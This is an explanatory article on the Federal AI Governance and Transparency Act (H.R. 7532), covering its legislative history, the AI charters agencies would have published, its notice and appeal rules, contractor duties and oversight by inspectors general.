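# The Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act (H.R. 7532, 118th Congress)

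## What the bill was and how far it got

The Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act (H.R. 7532) was a bill in the US House of Representatives that would have written into law rules for how federal agencies use artificial intelligence. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, introduced it on 5 March 2024 with Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat. The committee approved it two days later, 36 to 3. The full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

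The bill covered the federal government's own AI, and applied to private companies only where they built or ran a system for an agency. The text approved by the House Oversight Committee appears in its report, *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (House Report 118-905, 2024). Under that text, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would have set AI policy for the whole government. Agencies would have published AI governance charters for certain systems, and the General Services Administration would have collected the charters on one public website. Agencies would also have had to set up procedures for notifying people affected by AI-assisted decisions, and to adapt their appeals processes where necessary. Each agency's inspector general would have checked compliance every two years.

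### Statutes, orders and memoranda

OMB is the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees agency management, including how agencies buy and run computer systems. It usually oversees management by issuing memoranda, written instructions that agency heads must follow. A later administration can withdraw or rewrite a memorandum without Congress's approval. An executive order carries more weight because the president signs it, but a successor can revoke it just as quickly. A statute must pass both chambers of Congress and normally needs the president's signature, and repealing it takes another statute.

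Codifying a rule means writing it into a statute. On 20 January 2025, soon after H.R. 7532 lapsed, President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, which Biden had signed less than fifteen months earlier. If Congress had enacted the bill in 2024, its requirements, as part of a statute, would have stayed in force through the change of president.

That protection would have been partial, though, because H.R. 7532 ordered OMB to write guidance and left the substance to OMB, as Congress often does. The bill required OMB to issue a memorandum implementing the law within a year of enactment and to review it every two years for the next ten years. An administration that disliked the charters could not have abolished them by memorandum, but it could have narrowed the class of "high-risk" systems that needed one, since the bill left that definition to OMB.

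### The rules already in place

By March 2024, agencies already had AI policy to follow, mainly in two statutes, two executive orders and a draft memorandum.

| Instrument | Date | Source of authority | What it meant for agencies' own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 | December 2020 | President Trump | Nine principles for designing, buying and using AI; agencies to prepare inventories of their AI uses and publish most of them |
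| AI in Government Act of 2020 | December 2020 | Congress | OMB to issue guidance on agency use; agencies to write AI governance plans; a federal job classification for AI work |
| Advancing American AI Act | December 2022 | Congress | More material for OMB to consider in its guidance; a statutory basis for the use-case inventories; OMB to identify four new uses of AI for modernization across agencies |
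| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | President Biden | Eight principles and about 150 requirements spread over more than 50 federal bodies, some of them on AI training, hiring and purchasing |
| Draft OMB memorandum | November 2023 | OMB | Proposed rules for agency use of AI, open to public comment; OMB issued the final version on 28 March 2024, three weeks after the committee vote |

The committee's own, longer list included a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2021 law that directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work on voluntary AI standards, and a 2022 law on AI training for procurement staff. It also included two nonbinding documents, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the institute's AI Risk Management Framework.

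The House Oversight Committee judged the results positive but "at times disjointed or contradictory". It attributed these problems to several Congresses and administrations making rules while the technology was changing quickly. At the committee's meeting on the bill, Comer added that the problems had made the policies hard for agencies to carry out and for industry to adapt to, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers federal technology.

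The committee's report supports calling existing AI directives "disjointed" better than it supports calling them "contradictory", since it cites no two directives that an agency could not obey at once. It cites a 2023 review by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties and technology, which found the agencies' AI inventories so inconsistent and unclear that the public could hardly tell how the systems affected them. This finding concerns poor execution of an existing rule and is most relevant to the bill's plan for a standard public document. The scale of AI use gave the problem some urgency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed 23 of them in 2023 and found 20 using AI, with roughly 200 uses under way and 1,000 planned.

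Much of the bill consolidated existing law. The committee identified several of OMB's duties under the bill as restatements of provisions in the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act, and the bill would have repealed the original provisions once the new ones were in place. The use-case inventories would have continued alongside the new charters.

### Why chapter 35 of title 44

H.R. 7532 would have added a fourth subchapter, sections 3591 to 3597, to chapter 35 of title 44 of the US Code. That chapter covers federal information policy, including how agencies collect information from the public, manage it and keep it secure.

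The House Oversight Committee reasoned that an AI system in a government office is already an information system, subject to federal rules on data, security and procurement. It argued that AI policy written without regard to those rules would sit outside the structure agencies use to manage their systems. It expected this to cause confusion, extra burdens on agencies and industry, and eventually competing legal requirements.

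The bill would have extended OMB's existing powers over federal information to cover AI, and given each agency's chief information officer the main responsibility for compliance. It would also have amended the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs the records agencies keep on individuals, so that the public notices describing those records would refer to any related AI charter. This fairly conservative design rests on the assumption that existing offices can take on AI as one more kind of system, provided they get clear instructions and have to document what they run.

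### From hearing to calendar

The committee named one hearing that it had used to develop the bill. At that hearing, on 14 September 2023, its subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation asked how agencies were using AI. All three witnesses came from the executive branch: Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; Craig Martell, chief digital and AI officer at the Department of Defense; and Eric Hysen, chief information officer at the Department of Homeland Security. The subcommittee held other AI hearings in 2023 and early 2024, including one in December 2023 on White House AI policy, but the committee did not name them as sources for the bill.

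Comer introduced H.R. 7532 on 5 March 2024. The bill's official record, kept by the Government Publishing Office, lists seven cosponsors, all of whom signed on that day. Counting Comer, the eight divided evenly by party:

- Republicans: James Comer (Kentucky), Nancy Mace (South Carolina), Clay Higgins (Louisiana) and Nick Langworthy (New York)
- Democrats: Jamie Raskin (Maryland), Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (New York), Gerry Connolly (Virginia) and Ro Khanna (California)

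The committee considered the bill on 7 March at a markup, a meeting where members amend a bill and decide whether to send it to the full House. Comer offered a substitute, which replaces a bill's entire text. The committee described the changes as technical and adopted the substitute by voice vote. The House Oversight Committee's page for the meeting, *Full Committee Business Meeting*, lists no other amendment to H.R. 7532. MeriTalk reported that the bill also appeared to pass by voice vote, but that formal approval awaited a recorded count.

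The committee vote was 36 to 3. The roll call published by the House Oversight Committee (2024) shows that 20 Republicans and 19 Democrats voted, while eight members did not. With only three votes against, at least 17 Republicans and at least 16 Democrats supported the bill. A bill on managing public comments in federal rulemaking drew more opposition the same day, passing 31 to 9, according to the House Oversight Committee's *118th Full Committee Voting Sheet Vote 4* (2024).

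Cost was unlikely to be an obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, estimated that the charters and reporting requirements would cost $6 million from 2024 to 2029, including $4 million in 2025. It expected existing executive orders and memoranda to satisfy most of the bill's other requirements, so it saw the added work as mainly writing charters and reports. The estimate depends on those executive policies staying in force, although codification was meant to keep the requirements in place even if the policies ended.

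After the markup, the bill saw no further action for nine months. The committee filed its report on 18 December 2024, with 16 days left in the Congress, and the bill went onto the Union Calendar, the House's list of reported bills that involve public money, as number 740. The Government Publishing Office records no later action, and unfinished bills do not carry over into the next Congress. The committee gave no reason for the delay in its report, and the House never voted on the bill, so its failure is weak evidence that the House disliked it.

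### Reasons for and against

The sponsors agreed on the bill's text but wanted somewhat different things from it. Comer argued for it largely on management grounds. In a statement MeriTalk carried when the bill appeared, he said that agencies were already using AI to save money and improve oversight, and that the bill would keep those gains while protecting privacy and civil liberties. After the vote, the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2024) emphasized bringing scattered policy together and setting a baseline for transparency.

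Raskin told MeriTalk that the bill aimed to improve public services without undermining constitutional liberties, and to ensure "the fair, just, and impartial treatment of all". Nearly the same words appear among the bill's stated purposes. He also valued the bill because Congress would need a regular way to oversee AI as it changed.

Higgins was much more alarmed. A press release from the Office of Congressman Clay Higgins (2024) said agencies were using AI to enforce laws without regard to severe risks, and warned of "authoritarian use of AI" to control and restrict Americans. The bill contained text on notice and human review from his 2023 proposal, the Transparent Automated Governance Act. His office said he secured these provisions during the markup, but MeriTalk's account of the bill as introduced already mentions notice and appeals, so they were probably in the text beforehand.

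These motives could easily conflict over a real program. One sponsor might see an AI tool that flags suspect benefit claims as a way to save money, while another might see it as coercive. The bill largely avoided that argument because it relied on disclosure and procedure and banned no particular use of AI. It also addressed concerns from both parties. It required OMB's guidance to address discrimination that violates title VI of the Civil Rights Act, and a separate clause stated that nothing in the bill permitted censorship of protected speech or unauthorized surveillance. The House Oversight Committee found common ground in favoring decisions informed by AI while seeking to prevent decisions based on AI alone without proper governance.

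The wider politics of AI remained unsettled despite agreement about agencies' own AI. Two weeks after the markup, the same subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI".

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, welcomed the bill the day after its introduction. Its *House Oversight’s Federal AI Governance & Transparency Act Is Right Approach* called the charters a critical provision, praised the evaluations by inspectors general and said that the safeguards would not overly constrain innovation. The endorsement is worth something, since technology contractors would have had to supply some of the information. NetChoice also said that the bill still needed changes but did not specify any, so there is little indication of what industry would have asked for later.

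No stated objection to the bill is on record. The three members who voted no published no explanation, the committee's report contains no dissenting views, and MeriTalk reported only praise from both sides at the markup. This is weak evidence that the bill lacked critics, because outside groups had only two days to read its 29 pages before the committee voted, and opponents had little reason to organize against a bill that never reached the floor.

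## Which AI systems were covered and what agencies would have to publish

H.R. 7532 relied mainly on disclosure, so its effect would have depended on which systems agencies had to describe publicly. The bill defined AI systems very broadly but required charters for only some of them.

### What counted as a federal AI system

The bill took its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The version that the House Oversight Committee approved defined an artificial intelligence system as any "data system, software, application, tool, or utility" that runs wholly or partly on machine learning or another form of AI. The definition covered dynamic learning, in which the system keeps adjusting while in use, and static learning, in which the system stays unchanged after its developers train it. It applied whether AI was the system's main purpose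 or one feature of a larger product.

The bill defined a federal AI system as any AI system "used in connection with a Federal information system". Existing law defines a federal information system as one used or operated by an agency, or by a contractor or other organization on an agency's behalf. A fraud-detection model on a contractor's servers would therefore have counted if it served an agency. Machine-learning features in an agency's word processor would also have counted, because the bill made no exception for ordinary commercial software. Because the definition said "in connection with" rather than "part of", it could also have covered a tool that an employee opened in a web browser to draft text for an agency file.

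### Two triggers for a charter

An agency would have needed a charter for a system in use if the system met either of two tests:

- **High risk:** The system carried a high-risk designation. OMB would have defined the category, and the bill set no criteria for it. Nor did the bill specify whether OMB or the agency would apply the label.
- **Records on individuals:** The system's training data, inputs or outputs included a record on an individual. Under the Privacy Act, that means information about a person that an agency maintains together with a name, number or other identifier. Medical, financial and employment histories all qualify.

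The second test applied whatever the risk. OMB could have interpreted it but could not have removed it.

A chatbot with access to personnel files would have needed a charter even if it only told employees how much leave they had left, because it uses records on individuals whenever it consults a file. It is less clear whether a general-purpose chatbot with no link to agency files would have needed one, because employees may paste personal details into it without the agency's knowledge. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies reported deploying a major general-purpose chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

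The records test might have covered even spam filters, which few people would call high-risk. A benefits agency's filter processes all its incoming mail, including letters about named people's claims. It is debatable whether an agency "maintains" a message that nobody has yet filed, but if it does, the agency would have had to publish a charter for its spam filter. The House Oversight Committee seems not to have wanted this. It argued in its report that simple workflow tools should not need the same controls as large language models with access to sensitive data, but the records test had no exception for simple tools.

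Some dangerous AI systems use no personal data. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Department of Commerce reported using AI to combine satellite fire detection with data on fuel, elevation and weather to estimate the chance that a wildfire will spread rapidly. An error could lead to deaths, but the model would have needed a charter only if OMB's definition of high risk included physical safety.

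Hiring is the best argument for keeping the records test separate from risk. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that requires extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Under H.R. 7532, similar advice would not have removed the need for a charter, because job applications are records on individuals. But the records test also had a gap, because the Privacy Act covers only citizens and lawful permanent residents. A system that screened only foreign visa applicants would have needed a charter only if it counted as high-risk.

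Section 3595 required charters only for systems that met one of these tests, but section 3594 required agency heads to ensure that "each" federal AI system had a charter. Section 3597, on inspectors general, used similar wording. Read literally, sections 3594 and 3597 would have required charters for word processors. The narrower reading, that only systems meeting one of the tests needed charters, is more plausible because section 3595 sets out the tests in detail and the committee's report describes only those two groups. The bill also directed OMB to use an existing interagency working group when writing its guidance, but repealed the provision that had created the group.

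### What a charter would have contained

The bill would have required every charter to include seven groups of information. Suppose, for example, that a benefits agency uses a system called ClaimSort. The system analyzes the medical and work records in each new disability claim, then places the claim in a fast queue for likely approval or in a queue for full review. A claims examiner makes the final decision. ClaimSort uses records on individuals, so it would have needed a charter whether or not it met OMB's definition of high-risk.

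| Group | What the bill required | Hypothetical entry for ClaimSort |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and responsibility | Name, purposes and uses; the office that runs it; contact details for the officials responsible for its outputs and its maintenance | Sorts new disability claims for the claims division; the division's director is responsible for outputs and an IT manager for maintenance |
| 2. Origin and funding | Other parties that developed, maintained, managed or operated it; related contracts, grants or other awards | A contractor built it under a listed contract |
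| 3. Training and testing | Types of data used, or the reason this information is unavailable; whether any of the data is public; a list of audits, tests and risk assessments, with contacts | Seven years of past claims, not public; one accuracy test by the contractor and one bias audit by a university |
| 4. Continuing oversight | How the agency tests, monitors or audits the system; how often, and who does it | Agency statisticians check a sample of claims every quarter |
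| 5. Use in decisions | Start date and expected life span; its role in agency determinations; other bodies that rely on them; any related notice or appeal process | In use since March; sets the queue, while an examiner decides; a federally funded state program relies on the decisions |
| 6. Data produced | Data that the system creates or changes; whether it is public; who else uses it | A priority score for each claim, not public; the fraud unit also uses it |
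| 7. Records on individuals | Whether the system uses such records; the Privacy Act notices that describe them, or the reasons for any exemption | Uses claimants' medical and work files; refers to the published notice for those files |

A claimant could have learned from this charter who was responsible for ClaimSort and whom to ask about the bias audit. The charter might not have included the audit's findings or the system's error rates, because the bill required only a list of audits. The House Oversight Committee wrote in its report that the charters would include the performance metrics an agency considers, but the bill's text does not list these metrics among the required contents.

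The charter provisions also would not have required agencies to conduct new assessments. An agency would have listed whatever audits it already had, and any requirement for periodic evaluation would have come from OMB's guidance. Canada goes further, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), with a federal directive that requires agencies to score the risks of automated decision systems and assess their impact through a transparent process.

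The fifth group was wider than the rest of the bill in that it would have required an agency to disclose any help a system gave with its determinations. The duty to notify affected people would have applied only when AI contributed "substantively and meaningfully".

### Publication, updates and secrecy

The bill would have required an agency to publish a charter before using a covered system. The agency would have posted the charter on its website and in the Federal AI System Inventory, the General Services Administration's central site, and published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal. Anyone could have searched the inventory or downloaded its charters in bulk in a machine-readable format, so a researcher could have found every system trained on medical records without visiting dozens of agency websites.

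Agencies could not have published charters before use for systems they were already running, and the bill set no deadline for those charters. Since agencies would have had to wait for OMB's guidance, an existing system could easily have run without a charter for a year or more.

The rule on updating charters appears to contain a drafting error. After a significant change to a system, the agency had to update the charter "not less than 30 days after such change has been implemented". Read literally, this required agencies to wait at least 30 days and set no deadline. The drafters almost certainly meant "not later than", because the House Oversight Committee's report describes a 30-day limit. The report also mentions a required annual review of each charter, but the bill contains no such requirement.

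Agencies could have kept a charter from the public, or avoided writing one, in four ways:

- **Waiver:** An agency head could waive publication with OMB's advance approval, after notifying Congress and the agency's inspector general. The bill did not limit the grounds for a waiver.
- **Classified information:** To protect properly classified information, the agency could send the charter to OMB, congressional committees and its inspector general instead of publishing it.
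- **National security systems:** An AI system used even partly in a national security system was exempt if the agency kept a complete, current charter that was not public.
- **Research:** A system used solely for research or development needed no charter.

Outside research, secrecy would not have excused an agency from writing the charter, so its inspector general would still have had a document to check.

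A separate clause would have weakened the bill's publication requirements by letting agencies withhold any information they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, whose exemptions include trade secrets, confidential commercial information and some law enforcement records. Agencies could have used this clause without asking OMB or informing Congress. ClaimSort's contractor might have argued that even a description of its training data was a trade secret. The current rules for use-case inventories allow similar withholding, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* bars agencies from leaving out a use to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. H.R. 7532 had no such limit, although OMB could have added one in guidance.

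### The record of the use-case inventories

Agencies' existing use-case inventories list individual uses of AI, whereas a charter would have described a system, which might have several uses. Each agency would have included its inventory in a public plan on its AI web page and could have drawn on the inventory's descriptions when writing its charters. The case for requiring charters as well rested largely on agencies' poor handling of the inventories.

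In its 2023 survey of 23 agencies, GAO compared their inventories for fiscal year 2022 with the government's instructions and tested the data for obvious errors. It left out the Department of Defense, which it had reviewed separately. The agencies had published 888 of their 1,241 entries. Twenty agencies reported using AI, but only five of them gave complete information for every use.

The errors at the other 15 were mostly basic:

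- Thirteen agencies left out required details, such as the responsible office or a contact.
- Nine reported a stage of development that was not among the permitted answers. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved".
- Nine listed research projects that the instructions excluded, 277 in all.
- Four included duplicates, and two included uses that they later decided were not AI.

Agencies' explanations included staff mistakes and differing interpretations of the instructions. Veterans Affairs said that none of the permitted stages fit its uses and that the form had no "other" option. Clearer definitions and a better form would have prevented some of these problems, which supports the bill's requirement for a uniform format.

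In a 2023 review that the committee had cited, the Center for Democracy and Technology looked at how useful the published inventories were to readers. The group reported in its *Comments on OMB 2023 0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023) that some entries were a full paragraph long and others one line. Many were too vague to convey a tool's purpose or whom it might affect, and most had no dates. Agencies also posted their inventories in different places and formats.

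The group cited Stanford researchers who found that three quarters of 220 agencies potentially subject to the requirement had no public inventory. This figure may exaggerate the problem, since some of those agencies may have had no AI to report. Among 49 agencies with publicly known uses, nearly half had published no inventory. The researchers listed the Small Business Administration (SBA) among the agencies that had failed to publish known uses, but the SBA told GAO that it had no AI uses. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general called for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

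### What the 2025 inventories still leave out

OMB published the combined 2025 inventory on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). That article reports that the total rose 105% in a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, because it uses a later, higher total for 2024. Even the lower figure partly reflects changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. FedScoop calculated that the government would still have added about 1,000 uses without NASA.

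Agencies marked 445 uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of these, including tools that summarize clinical data, according to Government Executive (2026). Agencies initially presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not. Agencies apply the label differently, so it is not a reliable guide to risk. Brookings found that, within the Department of Homeland Security, Customs and Border Protection counted uses as high-impact even when the AI's output was not the main basis for a decision, while Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not count similar uses.

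Many entries are also incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on managing risk, and that most entries in the full inventory gave no details of how the agency had developed or acquired the AI. Some agencies did not give their uses permanent identifiers, so outsiders cannot track those uses from year to year. The Department of Justice acknowledged withholding some information, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The Department of Labor has since filled some gaps by adding risk management entries in April 2026, FedScoop reported. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) still complained that month of missing details and unclear risk classifications, much as it had in 2023.

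Blank fields are a failure of compliance, and a charter could have suffered from them too. Other omissions come from the form itself. Compared with the charter, OMB's 2025 form asks for much less about responsibility and about the system's role in decisions:

| Charter item | Closest field in the 2025 inventory |
|---|---|
| Officials responsible for outputs and maintenance | One email address, which the agency can replace with a general inquiries address |
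| Contracts, grants and other awards | Whether the system came from a vendor, and the vendor's name |
| List of audits and assessments, with contacts | Multiple-choice questions on testing and review, only for deployed high-impact uses |
| How often testing takes place, and who does it | Whether a monitoring process exists, only for deployed high-impact uses |
| Role in agency determinations, and who else relies on them | No direct equivalent |
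| Data produced, and who else uses it | A description of the outputs |
| Privacy Act notices | Whether the use involves personal information, and a link to any public privacy assessment |

The inventory form also covers information that the bill did not require in charters. OMB asks each agency for the demographic variables a model uses, the benefits the agency expects, and a link to any public source code. For deployed high-impact uses, it asks about potential impacts and whether the AI has a fail-safe.

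The inventories exclude some AI that the bill would have covered. The Department of Defense does not have to submit one. H.R. 7532 exempted national security systems but not the whole department, so an AI tool for Pentagon payroll would probably have needed a public charter. OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including sorting email, drafting documents and transcribing meetings, unless a particular use is high-impact. The bill would have required a separate charter for each of those tools that used records on individuals.

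## Notice, appeals, contracts and enforcement

A charter would have described an AI system to the general public. A person whose claim an agency had refused would also have needed to know that AI played a part in the decision and how to contest it. H.R. 7532 covered notice and appeals in four short paragraphs and left most of the detail to OMB and the agencies.

### When an agency would have owed notice

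The bill, as the House Oversight Committee approved it, would have required each agency to set up procedures for notifying people and organizations when AI played a large enough part in a determination about them. OMB would have written guidance on these procedures, including what a plain-language notice should contain, with examples.

The notice duty covered determinations "based solely on" the output of a federal AI system, and those "substantively and meaningfully informed, augmented, or assisted by" one. A determination is based solely on AI if, for example, a model rejects an application and no person reviews it. The second category is harder to apply because the bill defined neither "substantively" nor "meaningfully". Without those adverbs, the category would have included almost any use of AI, even correcting the spelling in an examiner's letter. "Substantively" suggests that the AI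 had to bear on the merits of the case, and "meaningfully" that it could have affected the result. Because the two words are joined by "and", an agency would probably have owed notice only if both conditions were met.

Suppose that ClaimSort, the hypothetical system that sorts disability claims, sends a woman's claim for full review, and an examiner then refuses it. The agency could argue that ClaimSort only chose the queue and that the examiner judged the file independently. The claimant could reply that the fast queue was for likely approvals, so the examiner knew that ClaimSort had not marked her claim as one. Her argument would be strong if examiners approved similar claims more often when they came through the fast queue. But the agency itself would first judge whether ClaimSort had influenced the refusal, and she might never learn that there was anything to dispute.

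The bill qualified OMB's duty to issue guidance on notice with the words "as necessary and appropriate", but it did not attach those words to the agencies' own duty to set up procedures. An agency therefore could not have decided on its own that notice was unnecessary. It would have had to follow OMB's guidance, however, which could have exempted whole classes of decisions. Some exemptions would have been sensible, since a detailed notice about a fraud-detection model could help people evade it.

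### What the claimant could have asked for

If the agency accepted that ClaimSort had played a meaningful part, it would have had to give the claimant a notice. A good notice might have told her that software had sorted her claim, that an examiner had made the decision, where to find ClaimSort's charter and how to appeal, but the bill guaranteed none of those details. It also did not entitle her to see her priority score or have it explained, although one of its stated purposes was to make AI understandable to affected people "to the extent practicable". The bill set no deadline for the notice, so it could have arrived after her time to appeal had run out.

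She could then have sought an "alternative review independent of" ClaimSort. Agencies had more freedom here, because they had to modify their appeals processes only "as necessary and appropriate" and offer the independent review only "as appropriate". If claimants could already appeal to an official who read the whole file afresh, the agency could reasonably have changed nothing. It could also have argued, less convincingly, that the examiner had already judged the claim independently. The bill did not change the eligibility rules, so a new reviewer could have refused the claim again.

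The bill required the review to be independent of "the" federal AI system but did not require a person to conduct it, so a second AI system would arguably have qualified. The House Oversight Committee's report described the review as "independent of AI", which would rule out a second system, but an agency would have had to follow the statute rather than the report.

The committee also slightly narrowed who could seek review. The bill as introduced, available in AGORA's *Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act* (2024), required agencies to offer review to an affected "individual, group, or entity". Comer's replacement text, the House Oversight Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), dropped "group". The change may have been made for consistency, since OMB's corresponding duty had always mentioned only individuals and entities. But a group might have been, for example,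 all the claimants with one illness whom ClaimSort scored too low. Scoring errors like this are hard to detect in a single file, and the amended bill did not provide for reviewing those claimants' cases together.

### The Transparent Automated Governance Act

The notice and review provisions came from the Transparent Automated Governance Act, or TAG Act. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it in the Senate in June 2023 with two Republicans, Mike Braun and James Lankford. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which Peters chaired, approved it a week later by 10 to 1, with Rand Paul opposed, according to the committee's *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023). Higgins introduced a House version on 22 December 2023 with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, according to Government Executive's *House lawmakers join push for agencies to disclose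 public-impacting AI uses* (2024).

H.R. 7532 kept the TAG Act's main ideas but changed much of the wording, judging by the House version of the *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023).

| Subject | TAG Act | H.R. 7532 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI, statistical methods and other computation, even on paper | AI systems only |
| Decisions | "Critical decisions" on listed subjects such as benefits, jobs, housing and immigration; OMB could add others | Any agency determination |
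| AI's role | Determines or substantially influences the outcome | Sole basis, or a substantive and meaningful contribution |
| Who receives notice | Individuals | Individuals and entities |
| Notice when dealing with a system | Yes, if the system contributes to critical decisions | No |
| Notice of a decision | No later than the decision itself | No deadline |
| Appeal | For a person harmed as a direct result of the system | No need to show such harm |
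| Independent review | By "an individual", as appropriate | As appropriate, with no reviewer specified |
| OMB's guidance | Within 270 days, with public comment on a draft | Within a year, with no comment period required |
| Expiry | After 10 years | None |

H.R. 7532 would have covered more kinds of decisions than the TAG Act, and it would not have required claimants to prove that software had caused their harm, which is difficult to do. The TAG Act offered individuals firmer procedures because it directed agencies to "establish" an appeals process, whereas H.R. 7532 directed them to modify the one they had. Washington Technology's *House Oversight leaders introduce government AI transparency bill* likewise described the review as an option within existing appeals channels. It is therefore unclear what H.R. 7532 would have required for decisions that people could not already appeal.

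The TAG Act would also have suited the ClaimSort case better. Its definition of a critical decision included "the assignment of a score or classification", so the claimant could have argued that her priority score was itself the decision. She would still have had to show that the score meaningfully affected her access to benefits.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs justified the TAG Act with examples of failures. Algorithms in at least a dozen states had wrongly cut off Medicaid help for thousands of people with disabilities, and applicants in at least one state were told that the formula was a trade secret. Neither the TAG Act nor H.R. 7532 would have directly covered those decisions, because states made them. The committee also cited a federal example, an app that Customs and Border Protection required asylum seekers to use, which had failed to register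 many people with darker skin. H.R. 7532 might not have given notice to people the app could not register, because they might never have received a determination. The TAG Act would have required notice at the point of interaction, but that notice would not have fixed the registration failure.

### What contractors would have owed

An agency that buys an AI system may not know what data the developer trained it on or how the developer tested it. H.R. 7532 would therefore have required OMB to issue guidance on buying AI, including which officials would be responsible. The guidance also had to cover the ownership and protection of data that contractors and subcontractors handle for the government, and how to protect training data and algorithms from misuse, tampering and sabotage. Agencies would have had to make their AI contracts consistent with this guidance.

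That last duty largely restated existing law. The Advancing American AI Act already directed OMB to find a way to align AI contracts with its guidance, and OMB relied on that provision for both *M-24-18* (2024) and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025).

The bill would also have required any company that built, provided, operated or maintained a federal AI system to supply the information that the agency had to report. The requirement would have applied to subcontractors "at any tier", so it could have reached a firm that supplied only the model inside ClaimSort. The government would have had to add it to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its main set of purchasing rules, within six months of OMB's first guidance. OMB would have had a year to issue that guidance, so the rule could have taken 18 months to arrive. It would have covered only contracts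 signed on or after the date of enactment, so agencies might have struggled to obtain details about older systems.

The contracting rule also almost certainly contained a drafting error. It referred to information that agencies must report under OMB's guidance "pursuant to section 3593(5)", but that paragraph concerns appeals, and OMB's guidance on charters comes under section 3593(7). Comer's substitute corrected the same mistake in the introduced bill's exemption for national security systems but left it in the contracting rule. The House Oversight Committee also wrote in its report that contractors would supply the information "necessary for compliance with this Act", which is much broader than appeals.

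The error would probably have done limited damage. The rule also mentioned section 3595(a), which called for the charters, so contractors would still have had to supply what the bill required in a charter. But they might have disputed having to supply anything OMB added through guidance, such as a system's error rates.

ClaimSort's contractor could not have used trade secrecy to avoid its duty to disclose information to the agency, but the agency could still have withheld that information from the claimant under the bill's exception for material exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

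The General Services Administration has since proposed a tougher contract clause for the AI it buys. Under the clause, the government could test a contractor's system for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without revealing its test methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). It could also suspend use of the system or end the contract if the contractor broke the clause's "Unbiased AI Principles". H.R. 7532 required contractors to provide information but gave agencies no comparable right to test.

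### Who would have checked compliance

The bill would have made each agency's chief information officer accountable for compliance. This official would have known where to find the systems, but might also have chosen or run many of them, and so would often have been checking their own office's work.

OMB would have overseen the agencies, using a power over information technology that it already had. Under *Title 40* of the U.S. Code, its director may take "any action that the Director considers appropriate" to hold an agency head accountable, including:

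- recommending a smaller technology budget to Congress
- reducing or adjusting apportionments, the portions in which OMB releases money that Congress has approved
- restricting the agency's use of its technology funds in other ways
- appointing someone else to handle the agency's technology contracts.

These are serious powers, but OMB may choose not to use them. Cutting an agency's technology budget is also a poor response to a missing notice, since the agency may then take longer to fix its procedures. An administration that cared little about the law would have had little reason to punish its own agencies for ignoring it.

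Each agency's inspector general, its independent internal auditor, would have evaluated compliance every two years. The inspector general would have checked whether every system that legally required a charter had one, whether the agency had kept it current, and whether any exemptions were justified. The reports would have gone to the agency head, OMB and two congressional committees. The first would have been due within two years of enactment, perhaps only six months after the contracting rule took effect, so agencies might still have been starting to comply.

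GAO would have reviewed OMB, the General Services Administration and the agencies, and considered whether the rules were keeping up with the technology. It could therefore have criticized OMB for defining "high-risk" too narrowly. The bill required these reviews only "periodically", although the Congressional Budget Office assumed they would happen every two years. Neither GAO nor an inspector general could have ordered an agency to change anything.

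### Remedies and limits

H.R. 7532 created no express right to sue and set no fines. It did not invalidate decisions that agencies made without giving notice, and it specified no consequence for using a system before publishing the system's charter. It did not bar lawsuits, so a claimant might have sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies in court, but phrases in the bill such as "as appropriate" would have given the agency a good defense.

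The bill would have amended the Privacy Act to require protection of the records that AI systems use, and that act already lets people sue over some violations that harm them. A claimant whose medical file leaked through ClaimSort might have been able to sue, as she might under current law. The bill's notice and appeal duties were outside the Privacy Act, so that act's remedies would not have covered them.

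The bill also had four rules of construction, which tell courts and agencies how to read a law. Two covered constitutional rights and exempt information. A third stated that the bill did not permit unauthorized access to, or sharing or use of, personal data. The fourth stated that the bill did not authorize any agency action that lacked a basis in the bill or other law. For instance, an agency could not have cited a published charter as its legal authority for facial recognition. The House Oversight Committee wrote that these rules restricted what agencies could do. This overstates their effect, because the rules would have kept agencies from using the bill to justify actions it did not authorize, but added no new prohibitions.

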